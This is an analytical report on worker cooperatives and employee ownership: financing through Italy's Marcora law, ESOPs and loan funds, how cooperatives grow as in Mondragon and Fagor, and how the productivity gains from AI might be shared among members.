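Tabuena-Ruddy (2025), in *Can We Create Mission-Driven Enterprises That Last?*, surveyed 14 cooperatives in environmental work and technology and found that limited access to capital was a common complaint. But 14 firms are too few to generalize from, and a firm with a poor business plan would also report that it couldn't get money.

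The SBA's guarantee rule is more direct evidence, because it can exclude a cooperative for reasons unrelated to its chance of repaying. Congress waived the guarantee requirement for cooperatives in its 2020 pandemic relief programs, and NCBA CLUSA reports that this helped more than 2,000 of them. Of those, 95 percent still existed in 2024. We can't infer from this how they would handle ordinary loans, because the government forgave much of the pandemic lending. The figures also cover cooperatives of every type and have no comparison group.

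The indirect evidence that cooperatives are short of money is mixed. Plywood memberships sold at low prices, and Uruguay's worker-managed manufacturers had no survival advantage. Both findings are consistent with a shortage, but French cooperatives seemed no shorter of money than conventional firms. All of this evidence comes from firms that started, so it misses any group that gave up because its members couldn't each find $60,000.

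Workers' lack of wealth probably prevents some cooperatives from starting, at least in industries that need a lot of equipment. There is much less evidence that banks turn down cooperatives they would lend to if investors owned them. If a bank requires every borrower to put up 30 percent of a project's cost, few groups of workers can borrow, even though the bank applies the same rule to everyone.

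### Italy's Marcora law

Italy passed the Marcora law in 1985 to help workers take over firms in trouble. CFI, a fund 98 percent owned by the industry ministry, has carried out the law since 1986, according to CFI's statement to parliament, *Esame del disegno di legge C. 2911* (2026).

The workers form a cooperative and invest their severance pay, an advance on their unemployment benefits and sometimes savings. Benveniste explains that CFI can match the workers' capital euro for euro and also lend up to twice the workers' investment. If ten workers invested €15,000 each, for a total of €150,000, CFI could add up to €150,000 in shares and €300,000 in loans. The cooperative would then have up to €600,000, or €60,000 per worker.

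CFI bears a large part of the risk this way without taking control. It is subject to the same one-third limit on votes as other outside investors. Its stake is temporary, so the cooperative must eventually find the money to replace it. The workers still risk their severance pay and benefits, which they would otherwise have lived on while looking for another job.

CFI's main loan now charges no interest and lasts from three to ten years, including up to three years before the cooperative has to start repaying the principal. It can't exceed €2 million or five times the value of CFI's stake. A chamber of commerce notice, *Nuova Marcora* (2021), sets out these terms. Ministero delle Imprese e del Made in Italy's *Decreto MIMIT 30 luglio 2025* (2025) kept the 2021 scheme and revised its procedures:

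- The borrower must be a small or medium-sized cooperative in which CFI holds or is acquiring a temporary minority stake.
- A cooperative can normally get only one such loan every 36 months, but those that workers form to take over a firm are exempt.
- Loans for investment can't pay for second-hand machinery. Workers who buy out a firm often want its old machines, but they can apply for a different loan that covers other investments or a year's working capital.
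- CFI has 60 days to decide on a complete application, or 90 if it needs more information.

The same 1985 law is the basis for Foncooper, a revolving fund for cooperatives in general. Regione Piemonte's *Deliberazione della Giunta Regionale 9 marzo 2026, n. 12-2306* (2026) approved the fund's subsidized loans in Piedmont for 2026.

Public finance supported a wave of buyouts in the late 1980s and 1990s, but a 2001 reform stopped new finance until 2010. CFI started financing buyouts again in 2011, relying more on loans and less on shares than before. Using CFI's records, Benveniste counted 310 supported buyouts between 1986 and 2021.

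The 310 buyouts all received public money. The count therefore leaves out any groups of workers who went ahead without it during the halt, so it can't be used to judge how much buyouts depend on that money.

By May 2026 CFI put its own total since 1986 at 332 firms and 10,588 jobs. For the law as a whole, Mancini gives about 600 firms and more than 25,000 jobs in *Enterprises saved by workers, jobs grow in 2023*. The larger figures probably include existing cooperatives that needed money to grow, since buyouts made up only 43 percent of CFI's interventions in 2023.

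### Has CFI got its money back?

Between 2011 and 2025, CFI approved €60.6 million for 99 buyouts with 2,936 workers, an average of about €612,000 per firm and €20,600 per worker. The scheme is small, with six or seven buyouts a year.

CFI reports that 22 percent of the firms have closed. It had invested €4.8 million in them, about 8 percent of the total it approved, so it can't have lost more than that on them. These figures don't give a default rate, because some of the surviving firms may be behind on their repayments and the newest ones have had little time to fail. CFI gave parliament no repayment rate.

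CFI also argues that the closed firms had paid taxes and social contributions worth more than twice the €4.8 million. The state gained from this only to the extent that the workers would otherwise have been unemployed or paid less tax, and some would have found other jobs.

Workers' unemployment benefits have been as important a source of capital for buyout cooperatives as CFI. Workers invested about €62 million of their benefits between 2016 and 2025, slightly more than CFI approved over a longer period. CFI therefore seems to provide far less, on average, than the maximum of €3 for each €1 that workers invest.

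A recent change in the law threatens this source. Workers now receive the advance on their benefits in two payments instead of one. CFI objects that its own contribution depends on the capital workers have paid in. In the example above, if only €100,000 of the workers' €150,000 arrived in time, the most they could raise would fall from €600,000 to €400,000.

The scheme also works badly for healthy firms whose owners want to retire. Workers there haven't lost their jobs, so they normally can't claim the benefits until the firm closes. CFI wants the government to make it easier for these workers to use their severance pay. In 2025 it also proposed an income-tax credit of 19 percent on up to €50,000 that members invest in their cooperative, which would be worth up to €9,500. Workers with no savings would still have to find the money to invest first.

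### Loan funds for cooperatives

Cooperatives can also lend to each other. Cgm Finance, which serves a network of more than 630 Italian cooperatives and social enterprises, takes deposits from members with spare cash and lends the money to others. In 2025 it paid an average of 2.21 percent on deposits and charged 4.40 percent on loans, Il Sole 24 Ore reports. The difference has to cover its running costs and any losses. This kind of fund works best when members need cash at different times. In a downturn that hits them all, depositors may want their money back just when borrowers can't repay.

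In the United States, Seed Commons raises and manages money for a network of local funds. One member, a Washington organization that helps people start cooperatives, lent about $10,000 to the cleaning cooperative Dulce Hogar. The cooperative had more customers than it could serve and needed professional vacuum cleaners for four new workers. It later repaid the loan. In Seed Commons' *Beloved Community Incubator*, an organizer explains that the national network does the administrative work so local staff can spend their time with the cooperatives. Starting from that first loan, the Washington organization passed $3 million in a little over five years.

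Local staff who know the members may be able to judge a borrower that a bank would reject for lack of collateral. But lenders tend to publicize their successes, and one repaid loan isn't enough to estimate how often borrowers default.

Britain's Solidfund works on a smaller scale. About 400 contributing members, most of them individuals, pool their money and decide together which cooperatives and training projects to support. The fund doesn't take people's homes or a cooperative's assets as security, so the contributors bear the loss if a project fails. Toomer-McAlpine (2026) reports in *Solidfund* that the fund has distributed more than £395,000 since 2014, or roughly £33,000 a year. That can help a group register a firm or pay for advice, but it is too little to finance much factory equipment.

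### How an ESOP buys a company

An employee stock ownership plan (ESOP) lets employees become owners without using their savings. The company sets up a trust to buy shares from the current owner. Either the trust borrows the money, or the company borrows it and lends it to the trust. The Small Business Administration can guarantee either kind of loan, but if the company borrows, the trust must end up with at least 51 percent of the company (*13 C.F.R. § 120.350*, 2022). Each year the company pays part of its earnings into the trust, which uses the money to repay the loan. As the debt falls, the trust credits shares to employees' individual accounts, usually giving more to those with higher pay.

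Suppose a company with 40 employees costs $4 million, and the trust borrows the full price for ten years at 7 percent interest. The company has to pay about $570,000 a year. Under the SBA's current rules, a firm that its workers are buying must earn at least 1.25 times its yearly loan payments, so this company would need to earn about $712,000. Lenders have to use past earnings, not forecasts, so a firm in crisis, like many of those that Italian workers take over, would probably fail the test.

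After ten years the company has paid off the loan. If it is still worth $4 million, the average employee has shares worth $100,000 without having paid anything in. But the company has spent $5.7 million of its earnings on the loan, and some of that money might otherwise have gone into wages or new equipment. If the company fails, the employees lose their jobs and their share accounts, though they keep any other savings.

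Workers don't need to be rich to buy a profitable company, because its steady earnings can finance the purchase in place of personal wealth. This doesn't help a start-up, which has no earnings yet.

Like an employee stock ownership plan (ESOP), a cooperative can borrow against a company's future earnings to buy it, but the Small Business Administration's rules make this harder. According to O'Brien, an ESOP that buys at least 51 percent of a company needs no money of its own, while a cooperative must provide 10 percent of the cost. For 40 workers buying a $4 million company, that is $400,000. Up to half can come from sources such as payments the seller agrees to defer, which leaves $200,000. In California, most worker cooperatives can't ask members for more than $1,000 each without high legal and administrative costs, so the workers could raise only $40,000 of that from their shares.

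### Cooperatives, ESOPs and British trusts

A British employee ownership trust also buys a company for its staff, and often pays the seller later, out of future profits. Unlike an ESOP, it normally keeps the shares permanently for the workforce as a whole. Employees have no individual accounts and benefit mainly through bonuses. The company therefore doesn't need money to buy back shares whenever someone leaves, but long-serving employees don't build up a stake they can take with them.

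| | Worker cooperative | ESOP | Employee ownership trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Members elect the board, one vote each | A trustee usually votes the shares, and employees need not elect the board | Trustees hold the controlling shares, and employees need not have a vote |
| Cost to the worker | Usually the price of a share | Normally nothing | Nothing |
| Personal wealth | Share repaid at face value, plus a capital account in some firms | Account that rises and falls with the share price | No individual stake |
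| Scale | 820 firms with about 13,500 workers identified in the US, including some that aren't cooperatives; 372 in the UK | Over a million workers in majority-owned US companies | Most of the UK's new employee-owned businesses, out of 2,337 in all |

California commissioned a study of these choices under its POWER Act. In *Promote Ownership by Workers for Economic Recovery (POWER) Act* (2024, revised January 2025), Levine considered whether a federation of worker cooperatives could improve jobs in low-wage industries, particularly for people who work through labor contractors.

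Levine concludes that ESOPs are better at building wealth than cooperatives. He cites a 2023 estimate that the average employee has about $180,000 in an ESOP account, and other research suggesting that this adds to people's other wealth rather than replacing it. Cooperative members accumulate less because their shares don't rise in value.

The $180,000 is an average across existing ESOPs, so it includes people with high salaries and long careers in successful companies. A low-paid worker whose small firm converts could not expect that much. A new cooperative of house cleaners has far less value to divide, whatever its legal form. Levine's evidence that cooperatives pay more is also limited. In a 2021 study he cites, workers in cooperatives reported a median wage $2 higher than in their previous job, but people often get a raise when they change jobs.

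In Levine's case studies of farming, health care, home care, retail and road construction, workers in both kinds of firm reported more dignity and influence over decisions, especially in cooperatives. Levine also thinks that lenders know too little about worker-owned firms, and suggests grants to train lenders and standard loan documents to reduce their costs. A bank has little reason to spend weeks learning how cooperatives work if it expects to lend to only one.

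Small scale is the greatest weakness of cooperatives. A staffing cooperative often has only five to 15 worker-owners. Levine found that short-term contract work suited worker ownership poorly because people in scattered temporary jobs rarely form a cohesive group. He recommends supporting umbrella organizations that provide services such as payroll and marketing to many small firms.

A firm can give workers both the wealth of an ESOP and the control of a cooperative. Levine suggests that California certify firms of either kind if they meet standards for governance and job quality, which might include a democratically elected board. For cooperatives, he proposes removing the SBA's personal guarantee requirement and raising the $1,000 limit on members' shares. A cooperative could then use part of an SBA loan to pay for its members' shares and recover the money from their wages. A $10,000 share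 would cost each member about $38 a week for five years, before interest. Members would no longer need savings to join, but they would owe money for a stake in a firm that might fail before they had paid it off.

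## Do worker cooperatives grow more slowly, and can they become large?

Most worker cooperatives are small, but so are most other firms. Cooperatives may add jobs more slowly once they are running, though the clearest evidence comes from one country, Uruguay. A few have grown to thousands of workers, often by hiring people who never became members or by buying conventional companies.

### Small firms, slow growth and a small sector

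When people say that cooperatives stay small, they may mean that the typical cooperative has few workers, that each one grows slowly, or that the whole sector does. Any of these can be true without the others. Suppose a country's cooperatives employ 1,000 people. In one year, the firms that stay open add 20 jobs, closures eliminate 50 and new firms create 100. The sector grows by 7 percent, but the firms that stay open grow by only about 2 percent.

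The median American cooperative has eight workers, but this is weak evidence that cooperatives have trouble growing, because many conventional firms are also very small. In Uruguay in 2009, the average worker-managed firm had about 13 workers and the average conventional firm had fewer than three, according to data in Burdín's *Equality Under Threat by the Talented* (2016). These averages are based on logarithms of firm size, which limits the influence of a few very large firms. Uruguay requires cooperatives to have at least six members, which explains part of the gap.

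Growth rates of individual firms are better evidence. Among surviving Uruguayan firms, worker-managed ones grew 2.1 percent a year and conventional ones 4.7 percent. At those rates, a firm with ten workers would have 15 after 20 years as a cooperative and 25 as a conventional firm. But in France, cooperatives added jobs more slowly than conventional firms in some industries and faster in others.

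Slow growth could come from members who don't want to share with newcomers or from a shortage of money. A 2009 Italian study by Francesca Gagliardi helps to separate the two explanations. According to Mitropoulos (2019), in *Institutional Complementarities in the performance of UK and French Cooperative Firms*, the study's main finding was that all firms found it easier to grow where local finance was better developed, but cooperatives benefited more than others. If members didn't want to expand, easier credit should have made little difference.

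Mitropoulos's own data on British and French cooperatives from 2007 to 2016 fit this. Cooperatives that had adopted some features of capitalist firms could raise capital internally, while more traditional ones depended on outside lenders. But he compared worker cooperatives with farm cooperatives, retailers and employee trusts, which differ in many ways besides their finances.

The next table shows how fast the number of cooperatives has grown.

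| Country | What the count covers | Earlier count | Later count | Growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | Scops | About 1,900 (2008) | 2,732 (2025) | 2.2% |
| Uruguay | Worker-managed firms | 145 (1997) | 203 (2009) | 2.8% |
| Britain | Worker cooperatives | 400 (2020) | 372 (2025) | −1.4% |
| United States | Worker cooperatives and democratic workplaces | 254 (2012) | 820 (2024) | 10.3% |

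The American rate may partly reflect a more thorough search. In Uruguay, the number of people in worker-managed firms rose by 35 percent over the 12 years while the average firm stayed almost the same size, so the sector grew because there were more firms. This fits Olsen's conclusion that cooperatives are rare mainly because people start so few of them. In Portugal, where cooperatives open and close less often than other firms, the sector probably changes size slowly.

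Regional totals often make the sector look larger than it is. In Spain's Valencia region, cooperatives of all kinds had 63,105 jobs and €9.8 billion in sales in 2025, according to Diari Valencia's *Valencian Cooperatives Exceed 63,000 Jobs and Nearly 10 Billion in Sales*. The newspaper equates those sales with 6.31 percent of the region's GDP. But sales include the cost of what a firm buys from other firms, which GDP leaves out, so the cooperatives' share of GDP must be smaller.

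### When members want different things

Workers who own a company may disagree about pay, hours, safety, where to locate and which department to cut, whereas investors mostly want a higher return. The legal scholar Henry Hansmann argued in 1996 that such disagreements make a company harder to govern by vote, and that worker ownership therefore succeeds mostly where members do similar work.

Suppose a cooperative has 60 machine operators and 40 drivers, and its members vote on moving to a new site. The move would benefit each operator by €500 a year and cost each driver €1,500 a year. The operators would gain €30,000 in total and the drivers would lose €60,000, but the move would pass by 60 votes to 40. If all 100 members did the same job and lived in the same town, the move would affect them all alike, and they would approve it only if it was worthwhile.

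Growth often makes this problem worse. A taxi cooperative can take on more drivers and still have members with similar interests, but not if it adds mechanics, programmers and a sales office.

Worker-run firms are most common in fields such as taxi driving and the professions, as Burdín notes. But taxi firms and law offices also need little equipment, so a shortage of capital would produce the same pattern. The plywood cooperatives are better evidence for Hansmann, because they needed expensive machinery and still succeeded. Most of their members did similar work, and the electricians and maintenance workers were often hired employees rather than members.

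Members can reduce these costs. In the example, the drivers could offer each operator €600 a year to vote against the move, and everyone would be better off than if it went ahead. A cooperative can also leave most decisions to an elected board, or split into smaller cooperatives when its members no longer have enough in common.

### Voting on each other's pay

Pay is a source of conflict. *Why are Worker Cooperatives So Rare?* (Kremer 1997) models what happens when members vote on it. Members put in money to buy equipment before they know how able they are. The cooperative can observe each member's output, but not how much of it comes from ability and how much from effort. Members then vote on how pay should depend on output. As in Montero's model of cooperative farms in El Salvador, a majority votes to redistribute if the median member's ability is below the average, and this weakens the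 incentive to work.

A simplified version shows how far members would go. Suppose each person's hourly output is a fixed amount that depends on ability, plus whatever they add by working harder. Each extra euro of output takes more effort than the one before. Members who keep everything they produce choose to add €10 an hour. If the cooperative pools a share *t* of all output and divides it equally, they add only €10 × (1 − *t*). The share that suits the median member best is:

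*t* = (*A* − *M*)/10

Here *A* is the average member's ability and *M* is the median member's, both in euros an hour. If *M* is €2 below *A*, the members vote to pool 20 percent, and everyone then produces €2 an hour less. Counting the easier pace as a benefit, the median member is 20 cents an hour better off, while a member whose ability is €10 above the average is €2.20 an hour worse off. If the median member is as able as the average, *t* is zero, and the majority has no reason to redistribute.

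In a conventional firm, people who lost this much to redistribution would quit, and that threat limits it. Kremer argues that cooperative members are more reluctant to leave because they would forfeit the dividends on the money they put in. His model therefore predicts that cooperatives will have equal pay and weak effort, but won't lose a large number of talented members.

The effect on effort can't be very large in most cooperatives, since they are about as productive as similar conventional firms. The other two predictions, about pay and departures, are easier to check directly.

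### Do the highest earners leave?

Burdín used Uruguayan social security records from January 1997 to April 2010 and found that pay was more equal in cooperatives than in conventional firms. At the 20th percentile of the pay distribution, workers in cooperatives earned 18 percent more than similar workers in conventional firms. At the 80th percentile, they earned 4 percent less. The pattern also held when he allowed for lasting differences between individuals.

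People who moved between the two types of firm earned 2.7 percent more on average in cooperatives, but the evidence for this difference was weak. Members, whose recorded pay included dividends, earned about 9 percent more.

He then looked at which members quit. His records had no measure of ability, so he used each member's position in the firm's pay scale instead. At any given time, members paid above their firm's median were 3.7 times as likely to quit as members paid below it. Members in the top fifth by pay were 4.5 times as likely to quit as everyone else.

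High earners might simply be more mobile everywhere. To check, Burdín examined conventional firms between 2009 and 2012 and found the reverse: people in the top fifth of their firm's pay scale were less likely to leave than their colleagues. Several other results also suggest that equal pay drives high earners out of cooperatives:

- High earners were less likely to leave cooperatives with wider pay differences.
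- High earners who had helped to found the cooperative were less likely to leave than those who joined later.
- When unemployment fell or conventional firms paid more, departures rose more among high earners than among other members.
- People in the top fifth who left gained about 7 to 9 percent in pay, while the average person who left lost money compared with those who stayed.

Kremer's prediction about equal pay therefore holds in Uruguay, but high earners are much freer to leave than his model assumes. One likely reason is that individual shares are rare there, so most members have little of their own money to lose by leaving.

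However, position on the pay scale is an imperfect measure of ability, because a high wage may reflect seniority or an elected post. Burdín also used a different set of records, from later years, for the conventional firms. He did not measure whether the departures reduced growth or output. If they do limit growth, the effect is probably strongest in firms that need specialists and experienced managers to expand.

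### How wealth kept people in the kibbutzim

Israel's kibbutzim took equal pay much further. Members of these communities traditionally owned everything in common and received equal shares of the income, however much each produced. Kibbutzim are more than worker cooperatives, since members also shared housing, meals and child care, but they are a good test of how much equality people will accept before they leave.

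*The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) treats a kibbutz as a form of insurance. Founders who didn't know how healthy or successful they would be agreed to share everything. Some later turned out to be more productive than others and could earn more elsewhere. The common property kept them from leaving, because members who left lost their share of it.

Suppose the average member earns €20,000 a year from work, and the kibbutz's factories and land bring in another €8,000 per member. Everyone receives €28,000. An engineer who could earn €26,000 outside has no financial reason to leave. If the property income falls to €4,000, each member receives €24,000, and the engineer would be €2,000 better off outside. To keep her, the kibbutz would have to let members keep at least a third of what they earn and share the rest.

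In the late 1980s, a government program to stop inflation unexpectedly left some kibbutzim much poorer than others, and new rules stopped them from borrowing from each other. Over 20 percent of members left their kibbutz between 1983 and 1995, and educated and skilled people were the most likely to go. Abramitzky found that fewer people left wealthy kibbutzim, which also kept pay more equal. Kibbutzim with a stronger socialist ideology kept pay more equal too, but ideology explained less of the variation in equality than wealth did, and it had no important effect on who left.

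A kibbutz's size made no difference to how equally it shared its income. Most kibbutzim had between 200 and 600 members, though some had more than 1,000. This is evidence that equal sharing can work in groups up to the size of a large village, not only in small groups where everyone knows each other.

From 1998, many kibbutzim began to tie pay to productivity, according to the Cato Institute. By 2004 only about 15 percent still shared everything equally. Kibbutz Negba had gained no new members for 15 years, but it nearly doubled its membership after such reforms, according to Stanford Magazine's *Farm Report*. This is only one case, and people may also have joined for the housing or the schools, but it fits the theory that strict equality had been keeping people away.

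### How Mondragon became large

Mondragon is the best-known large group of worker cooperatives. It was inspired by José María Arizmendiarrieta, a Catholic priest who had started a technical school. Former students of the school founded the first firm in 1956. Three years later the movement opened its own bank, which collected local people's savings and lent them to cooperatives. Bank staff also planned new cooperatives and helped manage them. The bank thereby overcame two of the main obstacles to founding a cooperative, the lack of capital and the work of organizing a group.

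Members also provide capital, both when they join and as the firm earns profit. Their individual capital accounts hold most of their entry contribution and their share of profit until they leave or retire. If 100 members each receive a credit of €3,000 a year, the firm has an extra €6 million to use after 20 years, before counting interest and payments to departing members.

Mondragon is a federation of 81 separate cooperatives, each with its own general assembly, so a bank clerk doesn't vote on whether to close a foundry. This reduces the conflicts Hansmann described, because each decision is made by a smaller group of people with more in common. Mondragon's total size is therefore a poor guide to how large a single democratic firm can become.

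The cooperatives insure each other. According to Mondragon's *Annual Report 2025*, each pays at least 13 percent of its profit into a fund for its division, which evens out incomes and covers part of the losses of cooperatives in trouble. Members who lose their jobs can transfer to other cooperatives in the group. A separate welfare mutual, LagunAro, spent €21.9 million in 2025 to help members whose cooperatives had too little work, and long-term unemployment fell from 563 to 410 people.

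Pooling has the same weakness as equal pay, because successful cooperatives may decide they would do better alone. The industrial group ULMA voted to leave Mondragon in 2022. Its sales rose 7.6 percent in 2025 to a record €1.24 billion, according to Revista Ejecutivos' *ULMA alcanza ingresos récord de 1.238,9 millones* (2026), while Mondragon's industrial sales fell slightly.

Enpresa Bidea's *Onnera Groupek Fagor Taldea utziko du* (2026) reports that 70 percent of members at Onnera voted in November 2026 to leave the Fagor group, a set of cooperatives within Mondragon. Mondragon had praised Onnera's strong performance the year before. The cost of supporting weaker firms may have influenced both votes, but a wish for more independence could explain them just as well.

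Pay gaps in Mondragon are narrow for such a large organization. Bloomii's *Mondragon* puts the ratio of the highest salary to the lowest at 9 to 1, citing an April 2026 study by the International Cooperative Alliance. The median ratio in the American survey by the Democracy at Work Institute and U.S. Federation of Worker Cooperatives was 1.44 to 1, but most of those firms are tiny and have little need for senior managers. A cooperative that wants to grow may have to accept wider pay differences to keep senior managers.

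In 2025 Mondragon had an average of 71,415 workers, sales of €11.3 billion and a profit of €619 million. About half of the profit came from its bank. Shops and food businesses provided 40,078 of the jobs, including those in franchised stores, and industry provided 26,975.

Mondragon added 1,346 jobs that year, an increase of about 2 percent. Only one in five was in industry, according to Berria's *Mondragon Taldeak 1.346 enplegu berri sortu zituen iaz* (2026). New firms now contribute little to the group's size. The 24 new businesses in its investment portfolio together have 350 jobs, about 0.5 percent of the group's jobs.

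### Why Fagor failed

Mondragon's system faced its hardest test in 2013, when Fagor Electrodomésticos went bankrupt. Fagor had grown out of the group's first cooperative and become one of Europe's larger makers of household appliances. In 2005 it borrowed heavily to buy Brandt, a French competitor. Spain's housing market collapsed soon afterwards, and so did demand for new kitchens. By 2013 Fagor owed more than €800 million.

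Mondragon's other cooperatives had supported Fagor Electrodomésticos for years with loans and contributions. In October 2013 the group's leadership refused to provide more because it no longer believed the money would save the firm.

Pooling couldn't solve a problem of this size. On a rough calculation, a 13 percent contribution from all of Mondragon's industrial cooperatives at 2025 profits would come to about €33 million a year. Even if all of it went to Fagor's debts, covering them would take more than 24 years. Continued support could also have endangered healthy cooperatives.

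Mondragon protected the jobs of Fagor's members much better than their savings. Members lost the savings in their capital accounts, and some had also lent the firm money. But Mondragon found many members jobs in other cooperatives and offered others early retirement. Workers on short-term contracts and staff in foreign subsidiaries had no such protection.

These transfers work only if other cooperatives have vacancies, so they protect workers well when one firm or industry fails but much less in a recession that hits the whole group.

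Fagor's failure is hard to blame on worker ownership. Conventional appliance makers also struggled after 2008, and plenty of conventional companies have borrowed too much to buy a competitor. Pooling losses may have allowed Fagor to put off painful decisions, but it may also have preserved jobs for several more years. We can't tell from a single bankruptcy which effect was larger.

### Do new workers become members?

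A cooperative can expand its workforce without expanding its membership. The table shows how many workers are members in several large cooperatives and groups.

| Group | Workers | Members | Members' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fagor group, Basque Country, 2025 | 5,306 | 4,630 | 87% |
| Fagor group, worldwide, 2025 | 9,910 | At least 4,630 | At least 47% |
| Eroski, 2025 | Over 28,200 | 8,336 | About 30% |
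| All Uruguayan producer cooperatives, 2009 | 12,706 | About 5,200 | 41% |

Today's Fagor group, which does not include the bankrupt appliance maker, reports that nearly all workers in its Basque plants are members but that almost half of its workforce is elsewhere. Mondragon's industrial cooperatives similarly have 9,708 of their 26,975 workers in plants outside Spain. These plants usually belong to conventional subsidiaries, so their workers have no vote in the parent cooperative.

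Foreign subsidiaries can also protect members' jobs at home, for example when a carmaker wants suppliers near its plants. The members gain from the expansion, but the workers abroad are ordinary employees, not members. Mondragon's mission statement promotes workers' participation in management, results and ownership, but the group keeps decision-making at its parent companies, most of which are in the Basque Country and Navarre.

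Between 2023 and 2025, the number of members in Fagor's Basque plants rose by 395. But permanent members fell by 357, from 4,183 to 3,826, while members with fixed-term contracts rose from 52 to 804. Most of the fixed-term increase happened in a single year, so part of it could reflect a change in how the group classifies people. If not, Fagor's recent growth has brought in members with much less job security than its permanent members.

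Eroski, Mondragon's supermarket group, expanded across Spain partly by buying conventional chains such as Caprabo. Acquisitions are a quick way to grow, but they bring in thousands of employees who never chose to join a cooperative and may not be able to afford a membership stake. About seven in ten of Eroski's workers are not members. The group finished reorganizing its debts in 2025 with help from several large banks and public lenders.

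Cooperatives can also cite efficiency as a reason to exclude workers from membership. In the two Mondragon buyouts that Bretos and colleagues studied, the cooperatives said they excluded many employees because they needed to stay flexible and competitive. The plywood cooperative Olympia Veneer had only 23 members left when they sold it, according to the Global Justice Center, an advocacy group.

In Uruguay, the combined workforce of all producer cooperatives in Burdín's data grew by 3,072 between 1997 and 2009. Members accounted for about 44 percent of the increase, so most of the new workers had no vote. Members' share of the workforce hardly changed, rising from 40 to 41 percent.

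The Italian region of Emilia-Romagna, around Bologna, has several very large worker cooperatives, including Camst, a caterer, and Sacmi, which makes machinery for the ceramics and packaging industries. Sacmi, like Mondragon's manufacturers, has conventional subsidiaries around the world. Smaller cooperatives in the region can join consortia that bid for large contracts and divide the work, so each can take on part of a job too big for it alone while keeping its own members and votes.

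The American drivers' cooperatives that have between 1,000 and 3,000 workers each grew large in a different way. Since 2020, the number of American cooperatives and democratic workplaces has risen by 34 percent, while their total workforce has more than doubled. If three cooperatives had 2,000 workers each, they would account for 44 percent of the workers counted in 2024, and the other 817 firms would average about nine workers each.

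Drivers' cooperatives avoid several of the usual obstacles to growth. Drivers often use their own cars, so the cooperative doesn't need to raise tens of thousands of dollars for each new worker. Members do the same job, which makes it easier to agree on rules. A ride-hailing app costs much the same to run for 3,000 drivers as for 300, so existing members gain when newcomers share the cost, as long as there are enough passengers. A manufacturer that needs expensive machines and many kinds of specialist has none of these advantages.

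## Could worker ownership spread the productivity gains from AI?

Worker ownership gives workers a share of whatever their firm gains from AI. But the firm's customers or AI suppliers may end up with much of the gain, and people who don't work at the firm have no claim on its surplus. Some proposals would reach more people through employee shares in large companies or through public funds.

### Who gets the money that AI saves?

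Suppose a firm employs 100 people at $60,000 a year each, and 70 people could produce the same output with AI services that cost $600,000 a year. The firm would save $1.8 million in pay, for a net gain of $1.2 million a year.

The AI supplier receives the $600,000 and pays part of it to the owners of chips and data centers. Competition among suppliers may push the price down toward their costs. A supplier without competitors could charge this firm almost $1.8 million and leave it with hardly any gain. A cooperative would be in the same position as any other customer, because its members can claim only their own firm's surplus.

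If investors own the firm and cut 30 jobs, they keep the $1.2 million saved. In a cooperative, the $6 million that used to cover pay must now also cover $600,000 of AI services, which leaves the members $5.4 million to share. They can keep everyone and shorten their hours, or shrink the firm.

| Choice | Workers | Hours each | Yearly pay each | Investors' gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 100 | Full | $60,000 | – |
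| Investors cut 30 jobs | 70 | Full | $60,000 | $1.2 million |
| Cooperative keeps everyone | 100 | 30% shorter | $54,000 | None |
| Cooperative shrinks | 70 | Full | About $77,000 | None |

Members who share the work lose $6,000 a year each but earn 29 percent more per hour. If 30 people leave instead, each of the others gains about $17,000 a year. Members who feel sure of staying therefore have a reason to shrink the firm, and they may be able to outvote the rest. The 70 who stay gain a total of $1.2 million a year, while the 30 who leave lose $1.8 million if they can't find other work. The 70 could fully compensate the 30 only if the 30 earned an average of at least $20,000 a year elsewhere.

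Cooperatives have usually protected jobs better than conventional firms when demand fell, which suggests that many would respond to AI by sharing the remaining work among members. But in a downturn members may expect demand to recover, whereas AI could reduce the need for their labor permanently. Members could also shrink the firm without dismissing anyone by not replacing people who leave. If 5 percent left each year, a firm with 100 members would have about 70 after seven years. The people it would otherwise have hired would lose out, and they have no vote.

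### What happens when prices fall

The firm keeps its gain only as long as its prices don't fall. If its rivals buy the same AI services, they can cut their prices to win customers, and the firm has to cut its own. The table shows how the gain changes as the firm's revenue falls, with output unchanged.

| Fall in yearly revenue | Investors' gain, 70 workers | Cooperative's pay, 100 members on shorter hours | Cooperative's pay, 70 members on full hours |
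|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.2 million | $54,000 | $77,000 |
| $0.6 million | $0.6 million | $48,000 | $69,000 |
| $1.2 million | None | $42,000 | $60,000 |

In the last row, the whole $1.2 million goes to customers through lower prices. Members who shared the work earn the same per hour as before AI, but 30 percent less per year. Refusing to use AI wouldn't protect them. If prices fell this far anyway, 100 members working full hours would earn only $48,000 each.

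Competition can spread the gains from AI more widely than worker ownership does, by lowering prices for everyone who buys the product. But lower prices are little help to people who have lost their income.

Lower prices may also lead customers to buy more. If they bought 43 percent more at the lowest price in the table, the cooperative could keep all 100 members on full hours at $60,000 each. Similarly, *Robots and Work* (Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun, 2025) found that between 2010 and 2022, employment rose by about 15 percent in American factories that adopted robots, compared with similar factories that didn't. However, the other factories lost jobs, apparently because the adopters took business from them, so the 15 percent overstates the jobs robots added overall.

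AI may also divide a firm's members. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) followed Dutch employees from 2009 to 2020 and found that robots lowered earnings and employment for people who did replaceable tasks, such as routine blue-collar work, while other workers gained. About half of both effects arose because firms that adopted robots hired people with greater earning potential, but the rest suggests a conflict of interest. If AI can take over the work of 30 members in a cooperative of 100, the other 70 can outvote them.

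### Do worker-owned firms automate?

Members might vote against AI to protect their jobs, or for it because they share the profit. There is almost no evidence on which they do. Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2024), in *Are Employee-Owned Firms Luddites?*, found no earlier research on automation in employee-owned firms of any kind. The heads of two Mondragon cooperatives told them that members don't oppose automation, because nobody would lose their job and everyone would benefit, though this is only the managers' account. Mondragon can also promise job security more easily than a cooperative on its own, because it can transfer members between its cooperatives.

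The three researchers then compared American factories with and without ESOPs, using 19 million job advertisements from 2010 to 2022. Because they had no direct count of robots, they dated a factory's adoption of robots to the first year in which it advertised a minimum number of technical jobs that required robot skills. Factories with ESOPs were more likely to adopt robots than those without, after adjustments for size, industry and year. Unions made adoption less likely in factories without ESOPs, but not in those with them. Factories whose ESOP resulted from collective bargaining were especially likely to adopt robots.

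A later summary of this research, *Corporate governance, ownership, and the introduction of new technology*, reports that plants with ESOPs also adopted AI more often than similar conventional plants. Adoption was more common where employees had more money in the plan. A larger stake may make workers keener on automation, but profitable companies also tend to have richer plans and more money for technology.

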